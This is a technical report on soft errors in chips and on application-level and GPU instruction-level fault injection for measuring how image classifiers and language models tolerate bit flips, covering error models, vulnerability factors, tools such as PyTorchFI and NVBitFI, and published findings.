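# Application-level and hardware-level fault injection for measuring the soft-error resilience of deep-learning inference

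## What is a soft error, and what does fault injection measure?

A soft error is a bit in a chip that changes from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, without damage to the circuit that holds it. The circuit works as before once the correct value is written back. Engineers also call soft errors bit flips, transient faults or, when a particle causes them, single-event upsets. Most soft errors have no effect on the running program. Some crash it, and others change its answer without any warning, which is the main worry for anyone who runs a neural network in a car or a satellite. Fault injection is the usual way to measure how often each outcome occurs. Engineers flip a bit on purpose, run the program, and compare its output with that of a fault-free run.

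### How a bit flips

The typical cause of a soft error is an energetic particle passing through the silicon. It frees electric charge along its track, and nearby transistors collect some of that charge. A memory cell stores its bit as a voltage, so the bit flips if the collected charge exceeds a threshold called the critical charge. At ground level, most of the particles responsible are neutrons from cosmic-ray showers. A neutron has no charge and cannot disturb a circuit directly, but it can react with an atomic nucleus in the chip and produce charged fragments that do. Alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the packaging can also flip bits, as can electrical disturbances such as voltage fluctuations or crosstalk between neighbouring wires.

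The logic gates between memory cells don't store values, so a strike there produces only a voltage pulse, which may last a fraction of a nanosecond. The pulse becomes a soft error only if a latch or register (a circuit that holds a value from one clock cycle to the next) captures it.

A permanent fault is lasting damage. Engineers usually model it as a signal stuck at 0 or 1, regardless of what the rest of the circuit writes to it. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) explains that writing a new value corrects a flipped bit but not a stuck one. In a neural network, a stuck wire in a multiplier can corrupt every product that passes through it, for every input, while a flip in the multiplier's output register corrupts one product.

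A soft error can persist even though it doesn't damage the hardware. For example, a flipped bit in the memory that holds a network's weights corrupts every inference until the system reloads the weights. In an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user defines by loading configuration bits, a flip in the configuration memory changes the circuit itself until the system rewrites the bits.

Radiation in orbit causes soft errors and slow cumulative damage, and companies now plan to put a lot of AI hardware there. In December 2026 NVIDIA announced a computing platform for SpaceX's Starmind satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*), with launch planned for 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*). Radiation-hardened chips exist, but they are several manufacturing generations behind commercial ones, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based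 AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for orbital AI as too expensive. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) instead proposes hardened parts for some functions and commercial accelerators, with redundancy and checking, for others. Under either approach, much of the arithmetic would run on chips not designed for radiation.

One good public measurement of soft errors comes from *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), which tested a Trillium TPU, Google's accelerator chip for neural networks, in a proton beam. The chip survived more cumulative radiation than it would receive in five years in the intended orbit, but its logic and on-chip memory produced roughly one silent wrong result per 17 rad of dose. At the expected 150 rad a year, that is about nine errors per chip per year, or about one in three million inferences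 if the chip performs one per second. The Google team thinks this rate is probably acceptable for inference but has not settled the question for training. On the ground, the standard example is autonomous driving, which Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, cite as a setting where even a minor soft error could be catastrophic.

### Where an injector can enter

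When an image classifier runs an inference on a GPU, the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, sit in memory. A framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow works through the network layer by layer. Each layer is an operation, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication, that combines weights with the output of the previous layer. For each operation, the framework launches kernels, small programs that thousands of threads execute in parallel. A kernel is a list of machine instructions, such as loading a value or multiplying two registers and adding a third. The instructions run on hardware that includes parts no instruction refers to, such as pipeline latches and scheduling queues, and all of this hardware is built from gates. A purpose-built accelerator has fewer levels between the framework and the hardware. Commands load a block of weights and stream data through a grid of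 multipliers called a systolic array.

Injection methods differ in where along this path they put the wrong bit.

| Method | What the injector corrupts | Where the network runs |
|---|---|---|
| Application-level | A weight or an operator's output, inside the framework | Any machine that runs the framework |
| Instruction-level | A register that a machine instruction reads or writes | A real processor, such as a GPU |
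| Microarchitecture-level | Storage structures such as register files, queues and caches | A cycle-by-cycle processor simulator |
| RTL | A register or signal in the circuit description | A simulation of the circuit |
| Configuration-memory | A bit that defines the FPGA's circuit | A real FPGA |

A register-transfer level (RTL) description represents a circuit as registers and the logic between them, and designers write it long before there is a chip. In a typical use of RTL, *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) overrides individual flip-flops in the pipeline of an 8-bit accelerator during simulation and follows the fault from register to register. A beam test on a finished chip is more realistic but allows very little of this, because few internal signals can be observed from outside.

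A hardware fault may never reach the application, or it may appear there as one wrong number, many wrong numbers, or something that is not a number. Chai and colleagues describe one run in which a single flipped bit changed a register value from about 0.2 to about $6.8 \times 10^{37}$. The change was so large because bit 30 is the top exponent bit in the 32-bit floating-point format, so setting it multiplies the number by $2^{128}$. (Flipping the lowest bit would have changed the number by about $0.000000015$.) An application-level injector could create much the same error by overwriting one value in a layer's output. In another run, the flip hit a register used to compute a memory address, and the GPU wrote a correct value to the wrong location. An application-level injector cannot flip a bit in that register because no weight or layer output corresponds to it.

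The names for these methods vary, so two studies that report "hardware-level" results may have injected faults into quite different things. The classification of instruction-level injection on GPUs varies most. Chai and colleagues group it with microarchitecture simulation, as a method that reflects the hardware. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2021), in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, count the corruption of machine code as software-level injection, because the fault originates in an instruction and not in a hardware structure. Ruospo and colleagues reserve "hardware-level" for circuit simulations and call anything that runs on a physical device "platform-based", which includes both FPGA emulation and a study that flipped bits in a network's weights while it ran on a GPU. *ENFOR-SA* (2026) sorts simulation-based injection into gate, RTL, microarchitecture and software levels.

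In this report, hardware-level injection means any method that corrupts the machine state of a real or simulated chip, including instruction-level injection. Application-level injection means corrupting weights or operator outputs inside the deep-learning framework without modeling the hardware, regardless of which processor runs the code.

### The procedure and its outcomes

All these methods follow the same procedure. The engineer fixes an input, runs the network without a fault and saves the output of this reference, or "golden", run. The engineer then chooses a fault by its location, bit and moment in the execution. Chai and colleagues, for instance, profile the program to list its kernels, then randomly draw a kernel, an instruction in it that has a register operand, one of the registers that the instruction reads, and a bit in that register. The engineer runs the program again with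 the chosen bit flipped and compares the output with the reference. Little can be learned about the whole network from one comparison, so a campaign repeats the selection, injection and comparison hundreds or thousands of times and reports the share of runs with each outcome.

There are three standard outcomes:

- **Masked**: the output is the same as in the reference run.
- **Silent data corruption (SDC)**: the program finishes normally and delivers a wrong output, with no warning.
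- **Detected unrecoverable error (DUE)**: the program crashes or raises an error and delivers no valid output.

Masking can happen in hardware or in software. In hardware, a modern processor executes some instructions based on a guess and discards the results if the guess was wrong, so a flip in a discarded result has no effect. In software, the program may overwrite the bad value before reading it. Neural networks can also mask flips through their own operations. For example, the common activation function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a flip that turns −2 into −200 doesn't change its output.

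When Chai and colleagues sorted the DUEs in their GPU experiments by cause, most of the errors that the GPU's software caught involved illegal memory accesses. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos group hangs (deadlocks and runs that exceed a time limit) with crashes, but other studies list them separately. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) starts from a review of 139 papers in which Ahmadilivani and colleagues found, among other things, that DUEs have had less attention than SDCs. This neglect is hard to justify because real radiation causes both. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2026), Memon, Graczyk and colleagues irradiated an FPGA-based accelerator during inference and recorded both loss of availability and silently corrupted outputs.

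Chai and colleagues tested six language models on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Averaged over the models, 21.7 percent of runs with one flipped register bit resulted in an SDC or a DUE, compared with 85.6 percent of runs with eight flips.

### What counts as a wrong output

Whether a fault counts as masked or as an SDC depends on how the experimenter compares outputs. Suppose a classifier scores a photo as cat 0.62, dog 0.30 and fox 0.08, and a fault shifts the scores to 0.58, 0.33 and 0.09. This is an SDC if the experimenter compares the outputs exactly, but it is masked if they compare only the top class, which is still cat. A fault that instead shifts the scores to 0.41, 0.50 and 0.09 is an SDC on both criteria, because the top class changes to dog.

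Measuring accuracy requires a whole test set and compares answers with the true labels instead of the reference run. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly without faults, and a bit flip in one weight then stays in memory for the entire test. The top class changes on 35 images: 25 go from right to wrong, 5 from wrong to right, and 5 from one wrong class to another. Accuracy falls by two points, from 90 to 88 percent, although the flip changed 3.5 percent of the answers and may have slightly changed the scores on nearly every image. Ruospo and colleagues use the same fall from 90 to 88 percent to ask whether such a device has failed or is only slightly degraded, and they offer no general answer. The answer presumably depends on which images changed, since a two-point drop from missed pedestrians is more serious than one from confusing similar dog breeds.

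A bit flip in a GPU register typically affects one inference and is gone before the next. To measure accuracy under such faults, the experimenter has to sample a new fault for each image or batch and average the results.

Language models have no single top class. Chai and colleagues count a run as an SDC if any token (a word or piece of a word) differs from the reference output, so even a harmless synonym counts. Their SDC rates are therefore not comparable with those of a vision study that counts only changes of top class, even if both studies used the same injector.

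### From injected faults to a failure rate

The share of injected faults that cause a visible error estimates the probability that a fault will cause one. The name of that probability depends on where the faults were injected.

The **architectural vulnerability factor (AVF)** of a hardware structure is the fraction of faults in its bits that cause an error in the program's output. Each structure has its own AVF for a given program. A branch predictor has an AVF of zero because a wrong guess about what the program will do next slows the program but doesn't change its output. The register that holds the address of the next instruction has an AVF close to 100 percent.

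If the faults started in a software-visible value, the result is a **program vulnerability factor (PVF)** or **software vulnerability factor (SVF)**. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos define a PVF fault as one that stays in a register or memory location until something overwrites it, where operating-system code running on the program's behalf can also read it. An SVF fault affects a single executed instruction of the user's program. Neither measure includes the chance that the hardware would have masked the flip before it reached software, so both tend to be much higher than the AVF. In Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos's simulations of an Arm Cortex-A72 processor, every benchmark program had an AVF below 10 percent, averaged over five storage structures weighted by size.

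The AVF is the factor that leads to a failure rate:

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_{s} N_s \times r_s \times \text{AVF}_s$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of bits in structure $s$, and $r_s$ is the rate at which each of its bits flips. Rates are usually given in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. The following example uses an imaginary accelerator with three structures and invented numbers.

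| Structure | Bits | Upset rate per bit (FIT) | AVF | Contribution (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight buffer | 8,000,000 | 0.001 | 2% | 160 |
| Accumulators | 500,000 | 0.001 | 10% | 50 |
| Control registers | 20,000 | 0.001 | 50% | 10 |

The total is 220 FIT, or one failure in about 520 years for a single chip. An operator with 10,000 of these chips would see a failure roughly every 19 days. The control registers contribute the least to the total because they have so few bits, although those bits are by far the most sensitive. An error-correcting code on the weight buffer would prevent most of the failures, even though a flip there is harmless 98 times out of 100.

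Fault injection supplies only the AVF column. The upset rate per bit must come from another source, usually a beam test. Entering a PVF in the AVF column would overstate the failure rate, because a PVF is measured only over faults that have already reached the program. For example, a PVF of 30 percent for corrupted weights would raise the first row from 160 to 2,400 FIT, fifteen times too high. The 21.7 percent that Chai and colleagues measured on the A100 also covers only software-visible faults, since each fault begins in a register that an instruction is about to read. Converting it to the fraction of particle strikes on the GPU that ruin an answer would require knowing how often the effect of a strike reaches such a register.

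## How does application-level injection corrupt a neural network?

An application-level injector corrupts either weights or operator outputs. These need different techniques because weights are in memory before the run begins, while operator outputs exist only during the run.

### Flipping a bit in a weight

To flip one bit of one weight, the engineer takes these steps:

1. Pick a layer, and then one element of its weight tensor (the multidimensional array that holds the layer's weights).
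2. Read that number as a string of bits.
3. Flip one bit and write the number back.
4. Run the test set and compare the outputs with those of the reference run.
5. Restore the original weight. Otherwise the next trial would start with two faults.

Steps 2 and 3 need a workaround in PyTorch, which has no bitwise operations for floating-point numbers. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe an injector called LLMEI that reinterprets the numbers' memory as integers, then flips bits using an "error map", a tensor with a 1 for every bit to change. They report that this made injection more than 1,000 times faster than converting each number with an outside library.

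The effect of a corrupted weight depends on the input. Suppose a neuron computes $0.5x_1 - 0.3x_2$ and passes the sum through ReLU, and a bit flip turns the 0.5 into $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. If $x_1$ is 0.1, the output is enormous. If $x_1$ is 0, the output doesn't change. If $x_1$ is −0.1, the sum is hugely negative and ReLU replaces it with zero, which may well have been the correct output anyway. Step 4 therefore uses a whole test set rather than a single image.

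The engineer must also decide how long the fault lasts. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) presents PyTorchALFI, a tool that can move a weight fault after every image, after every batch or only after a full pass through the test data. The last option resembles a bit flip that stays in memory until the system reloads the weights.

### Corrupting an operator's output

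An operator's output doesn't exist until the operator runs, so the injector has to corrupt it during inference. In PyTorch, it can do this with a forward hook, a function that the framework runs each time a chosen layer finishes. The hook receives the layer's output and can change it before the next layer reads it. The injector doesn't need to restore the original output afterward, because the layer computes a new one on the next inference.

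In *PyTorchFI*, Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) considered two other designs before choosing hooks. Adding a perturbing layer after every convolution would have required users to rewrite each network, and editing PyTorch's source code might have required separate versions for CPUs and GPUs. Their tool first runs one dummy inference to record the number and shape of the layers. The user then specifies a layer, a feature map (one channel of the layer's output) and a position in it, and the hook corrupts the number there.

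TensorFlow originally made this harder because a program could not change its graph of operations after building it. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) works around this by copying the entire graph and giving the copy operators that can inject faults. Each run executes either the original or the copy. The paper also states an assumption that all operator-output injection relies on, which is that a fault inside an operator affects only that operator's output.

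Weight faults usually spread further than output faults. A convolution applies each weight at every position of the image, so a flipped bit in a weight disturbs a whole feature map rather than a single output value. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MRFI*, flipped one bit in the first convolution of VGG-11, an image classifier, and averaged the effect over 10,000 images. Accuracy stayed at 76.49 percent when the flipped bit was in an output and fell to 76.34 percent when it was in a weight. Nearly every value in the last layers differed from the reference run even though accuracy barely changed, so the number of corrupted values is a poor guide to whether the answer is wrong.

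### What a flip does to the number

A 32-bit float has one sign bit (bit 31), eight exponent bits (30 to 23) and 23 mantissa bits (22 to 0). Apart from some special cases, its value is

$$(-1)^s \times 1.m \times 2^{e-127}$$

where $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ the exponent field and $m$ the mantissa. The number 0.5 has $e = 126$, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping bit 30 adds 128 to the exponent field, so the new value is $2^{254-127} = 2^{127}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Other bits do far less.

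| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| 31 (sign) | −0.5 |
| 30 (top exponent bit) | $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |
| 29 (next exponent bit) | $2.7 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| 23 (lowest exponent bit) | 1.0 |
| 22 (top mantissa bit) | 0.75 |
| 0 (lowest mantissa bit) | 0.50000006 |

Flipping bit 30 of a 32-bit float turns 0, whose bits are all 0, into 2.0, because the exponent field becomes 128. The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), because it makes the exponent field all ones, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN.

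The pattern in the table holds for most numbers in a typical network. Any value between about 0.008 and 2 in magnitude has an exponent field that begins 01111. Only flipping bit 30, the leading 0, can make the value enormous. Flipping one of the four ones shrinks it, and flipping one of the three bits after them changes it by a factor of 16 at most.

A quantized network stores its numbers as small integers and multiplies each by a scale factor, which limits how far a bit flip can move a value. In a signed 8-bit integer the top bit is worth −128, so flipping it in 64 (01000000) gives −64 (11000000). With a scale factor of 0.01, the flip changes 0.64 to −0.64. This is a serious error, but no single flip can move a number by more than 1.28 at this scale. Errors can be much larger in 16-bit floating-point formats. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768 in float16, which has five exponent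 bits, and $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ in bfloat16, which has eight.

### Error models

An error model is the rule for which values to corrupt and how. These are the usual ones.

| Error model | Rule | Effect on a 32-bit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single flip | Invert one bit of one number per run | Anything in the table above |
| Bit error rate | Invert every bit independently with probability $p$ | Usually none, as $p$ is tiny |
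| Stuck bit | Force one bit to 0 or 1 on every use | $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ if bit 30 is stuck at 1, no change if it is stuck at 0 |
| Random value | Replace the number with a random one | For example, −0.37 |
| Scaled value | Multiply the number by a factor | 5.0 for a factor of 10 |

The stuck bit represents a permanent fault, while the other corruptions usually represent soft errors. Scaling a value generalizes the exponent flip, because flipping any exponent bit in an ordinary float multiplies or divides the value by a power of two. Researchers can also derive the corruption rule from hardware measurements.

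Most studies of convolutional networks use a single bit flip. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022) justify this choice because soft errors are rare relative to the length of a run, and because earlier work found that multiple flips behave much like single ones. A more recent result casts some doubt on the second reason. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in the weights of Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, and measured its accuracy on 13 tasks. Average accuracy was 65.5 percent without faults, 64.0 percent with one flip and 61.9 percent with two flips in the same weight. They describe the drop from one flip to two as slight, but the second flip more than doubled the accuracy loss.

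At a bit error rate of $p$, the expected number of flips in a network with $N$ bits is $N \times p$. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so a rate of $10^{-9}$ flips about 112 of them, while at $10^{-12}$ only about one run in ten contains a flip. Testing every bit against a random number is slow, so MRFI draws the number of errors from a Poisson distribution with mean $N \times p$ and then picks their positions. Rounding the mean to a whole number would be simpler, but Huang, Liu and colleagues found that it distorts the results at low error rates.

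Some error models leave out the most harmful faults. PyTorchFI's default random value lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot produce the enormous numbers that can result from flipping bit 30. In *GoldenTransformer* (2025), an injector for transformers (the architecture behind language models), the built-in bit-flip fault affects only the mantissa. A network could look robust under either model but be fragile under random bit flips.

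Researchers also disagree about which numbers to corrupt, and the right choice can depend on the chip. *ReaLM* (2025) injects only computation errors into language models, on the assumption that error-correcting codes protect the memory. Wen and colleagues instead corrupt the weights, because they are considering accelerators whose on-chip memory suffers multiple bit flips.

### The tools

Ares was an early tool of this kind. In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) used it for what they call the first large-scale empirical study of the resilience of deep networks. They found that fault tolerance varied by orders of magnitude between models and types of layer, and they report that the tool came within 12 percent of real hardware. The next tools mainly gave users more control over the fault.

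| Tool | Framework | What it can corrupt | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ares (2018) | Keras, later PyTorch | Weights and layer outputs | Error rate, layer, quantization |
| TensorFI (2020) | TensorFlow | Operator outputs only | Type of operator, probability for each, one fault per run or several |
| PyTorchFI (2020) | PyTorch | Weights and convolution outputs | Exact position, number of faults, custom error models |
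| PyTorchALFI (2023) | PyTorch | Weights or layer outputs, but not both in one run | Range of bits, layers, faults per image, duration of weight faults |
| MRFI (2023) | PyTorch | Weights and layer outputs | Separate settings for each layer, down to channel, neuron and bit; quantization; error rate or fixed number |

PyTorchALFI's main addition is record-keeping. It draws all the faults before the campaign starts and saves them to a file, so another team can apply the same faults to another version of the network. Picking layers with equal probability would hit each weight in a small layer more often than each weight in a large one, so the tool can also weight layers by their share of the elements. MRFI adds "observers", which measure how far the values in each layer differ from those in the reference run.

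All five tools predate 2025, and some are better maintained than others. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, last checked PyTorchFI in February 2025, its code had not changed since July 2024 and 15 issues were open. TensorFI's developers updated it for TensorFlow 2, but Laskar and colleagues found that the new version could handle only networks in which each layer feeds just the next one. This excludes ResNet and many other common designs, so they wrote an extension, TensorFI+, that traces the branches. *LLTFI* (Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2022) describes an injector by some of TensorFI's developers that works across frameworks. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains Ares, PyTorchALFI or MRFI. Recent work on transformers uses newer tools built on PyTorch, including GoldenTransformer, LLMEI, and Huang, Di and Li's LLMFI.

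### Findings for image classifiers

*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) is the most influential early study, though it is a borderline case of application-level injection. The researchers had no circuit description of an accelerator, so they matched each line of a C++ neural-network simulator to a part of a generic accelerator, then corrupted the values those lines computed. They tested four image classifiers (AlexNet, CaffeNet, NiN and ConvNet) and six number formats, injecting 3,000 random single-bit faults per latch, one per run.

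One study defined four kinds of silent data corruption (SDC). In the main one, SDC-1, the top class differs from that of the fault-free run. In the second, the new top class is also outside the original top five. The other two are changes of more than 10 percent and more than 20 percent in the top class's confidence score. The four criteria gave nearly the same rates for the networks with 1,000 classes. The rates differed widely for ConvNet, which has only ten classes, because a wrong answer among ten classes is still likely to be one of the original top five.

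The number format made a large difference. These are the SDC-1 rates for AlexNet, and the float16 figure comes from *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues (2025).

| Format | Largest magnitude | SDC-1 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit fixed-point, 21 integer bits | About 2 million | 7.19% |
| 32-bit float | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | 0.38% |
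| 16-bit float | 65,504 | 0.32% |
| 32-bit fixed-point, 5 integer bits | 32 | About 0.03% |

The formats in the first and last rows use the same number of bits, but their rates differ by a factor of 240. (The retrospective gives the factor as 260 and calls the two formats floating-point, but the original paper defines them as fixed-point.) Li and colleagues conclude that designers should choose a format with just enough range for the network. Range can't fully explain the rates, since the 32-bit float has by far the largest range but only the second-highest rate. The number of bits that can make a small value abnormally large probably matters too. AlexNet's values stay below about 700, and roughly ten of the 32 bits in the first format can push a small number past that, compared with mostly just the top exponent bit in a float.

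The results for single bits fit this account. In the floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to cause SDCs, and flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0. In AlexNet with 16-bit floats, 80 percent of the corrupted values that led to an SDC lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with 9.67 percent of the harmless ones. This difference suggested a low-overhead defence that records each layer's normal range in advance and flags any value well outside it. In the retrospective's tests on three of the networks, such a check caught 92.5 percent of the faults that would have caused an SDC.

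The effect of a layer's position depended on the network. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, faults in the first two layers rarely changed the answer, because a normalization step after each layer pulled extreme values closer to their neighbours. NiN has no such step, and faults changed its answer at roughly the same rate in every layer. Fully connected layers near the output were more sensitive because each of their values feeds every value in the next layer. Pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small area) and ReLU erased about 84 percent of the faults in AlexNet before the last layer.

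Later figures are hard to compare because the error models differ. Mahmoud and colleagues ran more than 107 million injections on six classifiers with 8-bit outputs, flipping one random bit of one layer output per run, and just under 1 percent changed the top class. Gräfe and colleagues report 11.8 percent for VGG-16, but they flipped only exponent bits, and in weights rather than layer outputs. Their rate is close to one in eight, the chance that a random flip among the eight exponent bits of a 32-bit float hits bit 30. If flips in the other exponent bits are mostly harmless, the two results may not conflict.

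The retrospective collects such estimates from several studies, in which the probability that a fault changes the output ranges from about 0.1 to 1.6 percent. On this evidence, it calls convolutional networks "naturally highly resilient." But the rare failures can be serious. Laskar and colleagues tested 30 models and separated mistakes that matter for safety, such as classifying a person as a mushroom, from those that don't, such as classifying a bus as a cab. About 5 percent of the models' ordinary mistakes were safety-critical, compared with up to 40 percent of the mistakes caused by injected faults.

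### Findings for language models

Huang, Di and Li tested three open models from 2023 and 2024 on reasoning, multilingual, mathematics and coding tasks. The models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To simulate computation faults, they used a forward hook to corrupt layer outputs. To simulate memory faults, they used a hook that runs just before a layer to corrupt its weights. Each run flipped one bit in a 16-bit float, and they ran each question ten times per setting. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt gave the same answer unless a fault changed it. They measured accuracy against the correct answers, so their figures cannot be compared with those of Chai and colleagues, who measured how often any token differed.

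The timing of the fault mattered most. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 79.4 percent when a bit flip hit a computation for the first generated token. The same flip at a later token had no effect, because the first token is the answer. On HumanEval, a coding test with long answers, weight faults did more damage than computation faults. When the fault occurred while the model was reading the prompt, average accuracy fell from 42.4 to 40.2 percent for a computation fault and to 38.2 percent for a weight fault, which continued to distort every later token.

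Bit position mattered here too. Flipping bit 14, the top exponent bit in float16, cut Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.0 to 62.8 percent, while flipping any other bit left it at 80 percent or higher. Flipping bits at random positions cut accuracy by 1.3 points, to 82.7 percent. One random flip in 16 hits bit 14, and a sixteenth of the 21-point loss is also 1.3 points, so this bit could account for nearly all of the loss from random flips.

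The same reasoning helps explain why Huang, Di and Li rank number formats, from most to least robust, as quantized integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float32 and bfloat16 have the same exponent field, but a random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit in float32, which has twice as many bits. At an equal bit error rate, though, a float32 model would also have twice as many flips, so most of its advantage over bfloat16 should disappear.

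Faults in the last three or four blocks lowered accuracy by one or two points more than faults in earlier blocks. The most vulnerable part of the last block was the down-projection, a matrix multiplication that compresses a long vector into a shorter one. Huang, Di and Li argue that compression concentrates an error and expansion dilutes it. This is plausible, but the down-projection's position as the final step of the final block might also explain part of the result.

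Wen and colleagues studied how answers go wrong as the bit error rate in the weights rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$. At low rates, most corrupted answers were fluent text with faulty reasoning, but at high rates they were strings of meaningless tokens. On coding tasks the change was abrupt. Faulty logic dominated up to a rate of $10^{-9}$, and above that every corrupted answer was nonsense. They attribute this to the strict syntax of code, but the number of flips may be a simpler contributing cause. With 7 billion 16-bit weights, a rate of $10^{-10}$ flips less than one top exponent bit on average, and $10^{-9}$ flips about seven.

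### The case for the method

People who use application-level injection mostly concede that hardware simulation is more precise, but they argue that they can't use it to find out whether a different number format or activation function would make the network itself more tolerant of faults. A simulation's result is specific to one chip design, since it mixes the masking in the circuit with the masking in the network. Application-level injection lets them change the format or function while holding everything else fixed, and it works before anyone has chosen a chip. Gräfe and colleagues also consider hardware simulation impractical for campaigns on a network with 10 million 16-bit parameters, which has 160 million bits that could flip.

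Application-level injection controls where faults occur more precisely than a particle beam can. Huang, Di and Li injected faults into one layer at a time of the key-value cache, where a language model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. On one benchmark, Phi's accuracy was 82.5 percent with faults in layer 8 and 73.3 percent with faults in layer 9. They don't yet know why, but an engineer could already use the result to decide which layer to protect. PyTorchALFI can run the original network, a faulty copy and a protected copy on the same images, with the same faults in both copies, so that any difference between the copies comes from the protection.

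Application-level injection cannot inject faults directly into hardware registers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest translating such faults into one or more flips in layer outputs, but the user then needs another source to know which flips a given register fault would produce.

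## How are bits flipped in the registers of a GPU?

Engineers can directly flip a bit in a GPU register in two ways. Instruction-level injection flips it on a real GPU while the network runs, and microarchitecture-level injection flips it in a simulated GPU. With either method, running the program shows which layer outputs change, if any, so engineers don't have to guess how a register fault would affect them.

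### How a GPU runs a layer

A layer runs as one or more kernels, each executed by many threads. Each thread belongs to a thread block, which the GPU assigns to one of its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the computing. The SM runs the block's threads in groups of 32, called warps.

Every thread has its own 32-bit registers. In SASS, the machine language of NVIDIA GPUs, the instruction `FFMA R14, R16, R13, R14` multiplies R16 by R13, adds R14 and writes the result to R14. R16, R13 and R14 are the source registers, and R14 is also the destination. Registers hold memory addresses, loop counters and thread numbers as well as the network's values.

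Large matrix multiplications usually run on Tensor Cores, circuits built for this one operation. An HMMA instruction multiplies two small matrices on a Tensor Core and adds the product to a third. The 32 threads of a warp execute the instruction together, and each thread holds part of the matrices in its registers.

### Injecting faults into a running program

NVBitFI is NVIDIA's own tool for instruction-level injection. According to the documentation of NVIDIA's *NVBitFI*, a campaign has these steps:

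1. Save the output of a reference run, leaving out anything that varies between runs, such as timings.
2. Profile the program by running it again with extra code that counts the executed instructions of each type in every kernel launch.
3. Draw one executed instruction in one thread at random, along with a register and a bit.
4. Run the program once more. When it reaches the chosen instruction, inserted code flips the bit, and the program carries on.
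5. Compare the output with the reference and classify the run.

The engineer then repeats steps 4 and 5 for each fault on the list. The tool can also flip two adjacent bits, set the register to zero or fill it with a random value.

NVBit, an NVIDIA library, inserts the code as function calls before or after machine instructions when the GPU loads them. Tsai, Hari and colleagues (2021) emphasize in *NVBitFI* that this requires no source code and that the tool modifies only the kernels it targets. Both features help with neural networks, because frameworks take many of their kernels from precompiled libraries. Profiling is still slow because step 2 adds code to every instruction. A faster option profiles only the first launch of each kernel and assumes that later launches are the same.

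Step 3 gives every executed instruction the same chance of being selected for a fault, so if one kernel executes 9 million instructions and another executes 1 million, about 90 percent of the faults occur in the first. This matches the distribution of real faults only if all instructions are equally exposed, which is doubtful when some take much longer than others.

NVBitFI normally corrupts the destination register just after the instruction writes to it. The flip can represent an error in reading the inputs, computing the result or storing it, since each of these can leave a wrong value in that register. Chai and colleagues changed the tool to flip a source register instead. In the `FFMA` example, a flip in R13 distorts the product and can also affect later instructions that read R13, whereas a flip in R14 after the addition leaves R13 intact. Two studies that both report flipping one register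 bit with NVBitFI may therefore have injected different faults.

NVBitFI's predecessor, *SASSIFI* (Hari, Tsai and colleagues, 2017), targeted the Kepler and Maxwell generations of GPUs. It followed much the same steps, but it inserted its code during compilation and instrumented all the relevant instructions in the program. In 18 scientific programs, at least 60 percent of flips in destination registers had no effect, and the share that caused an SDC ranged from 0 to 21 percent.

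SASSIFI could also corrupt the address that an instruction writes to, which often did more damage than corrupting the value. Another mode imitated a particle strike on the register file, the memory that holds the registers. It picked a random register from those assigned to a thread and monitored the instructions that followed. If the program overwrote the register before reading it, the tool counted the fault as masked and stopped the run early. Hari and colleagues multiplied the SDC rate by the fraction of physical registers in use to get the register file's AVF for SDCs, which was 7.5 percent in one physics simulation and 0.7 percent in another.

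### Aiming at a particular layer

NVBitFI identifies a kernel by its name and launch number, neither of which identifies a layer of the network. *TensorDynamic* (Jia, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix-multiplication kernel that runs 50 times per batch. To target layer 4 in batch 2, the user has to enter $(2 \times 50) + 4 = 104$ as the launch number. That number becomes wrong if someone changes the model or the batch size, or if the software fuses two kernels into one.

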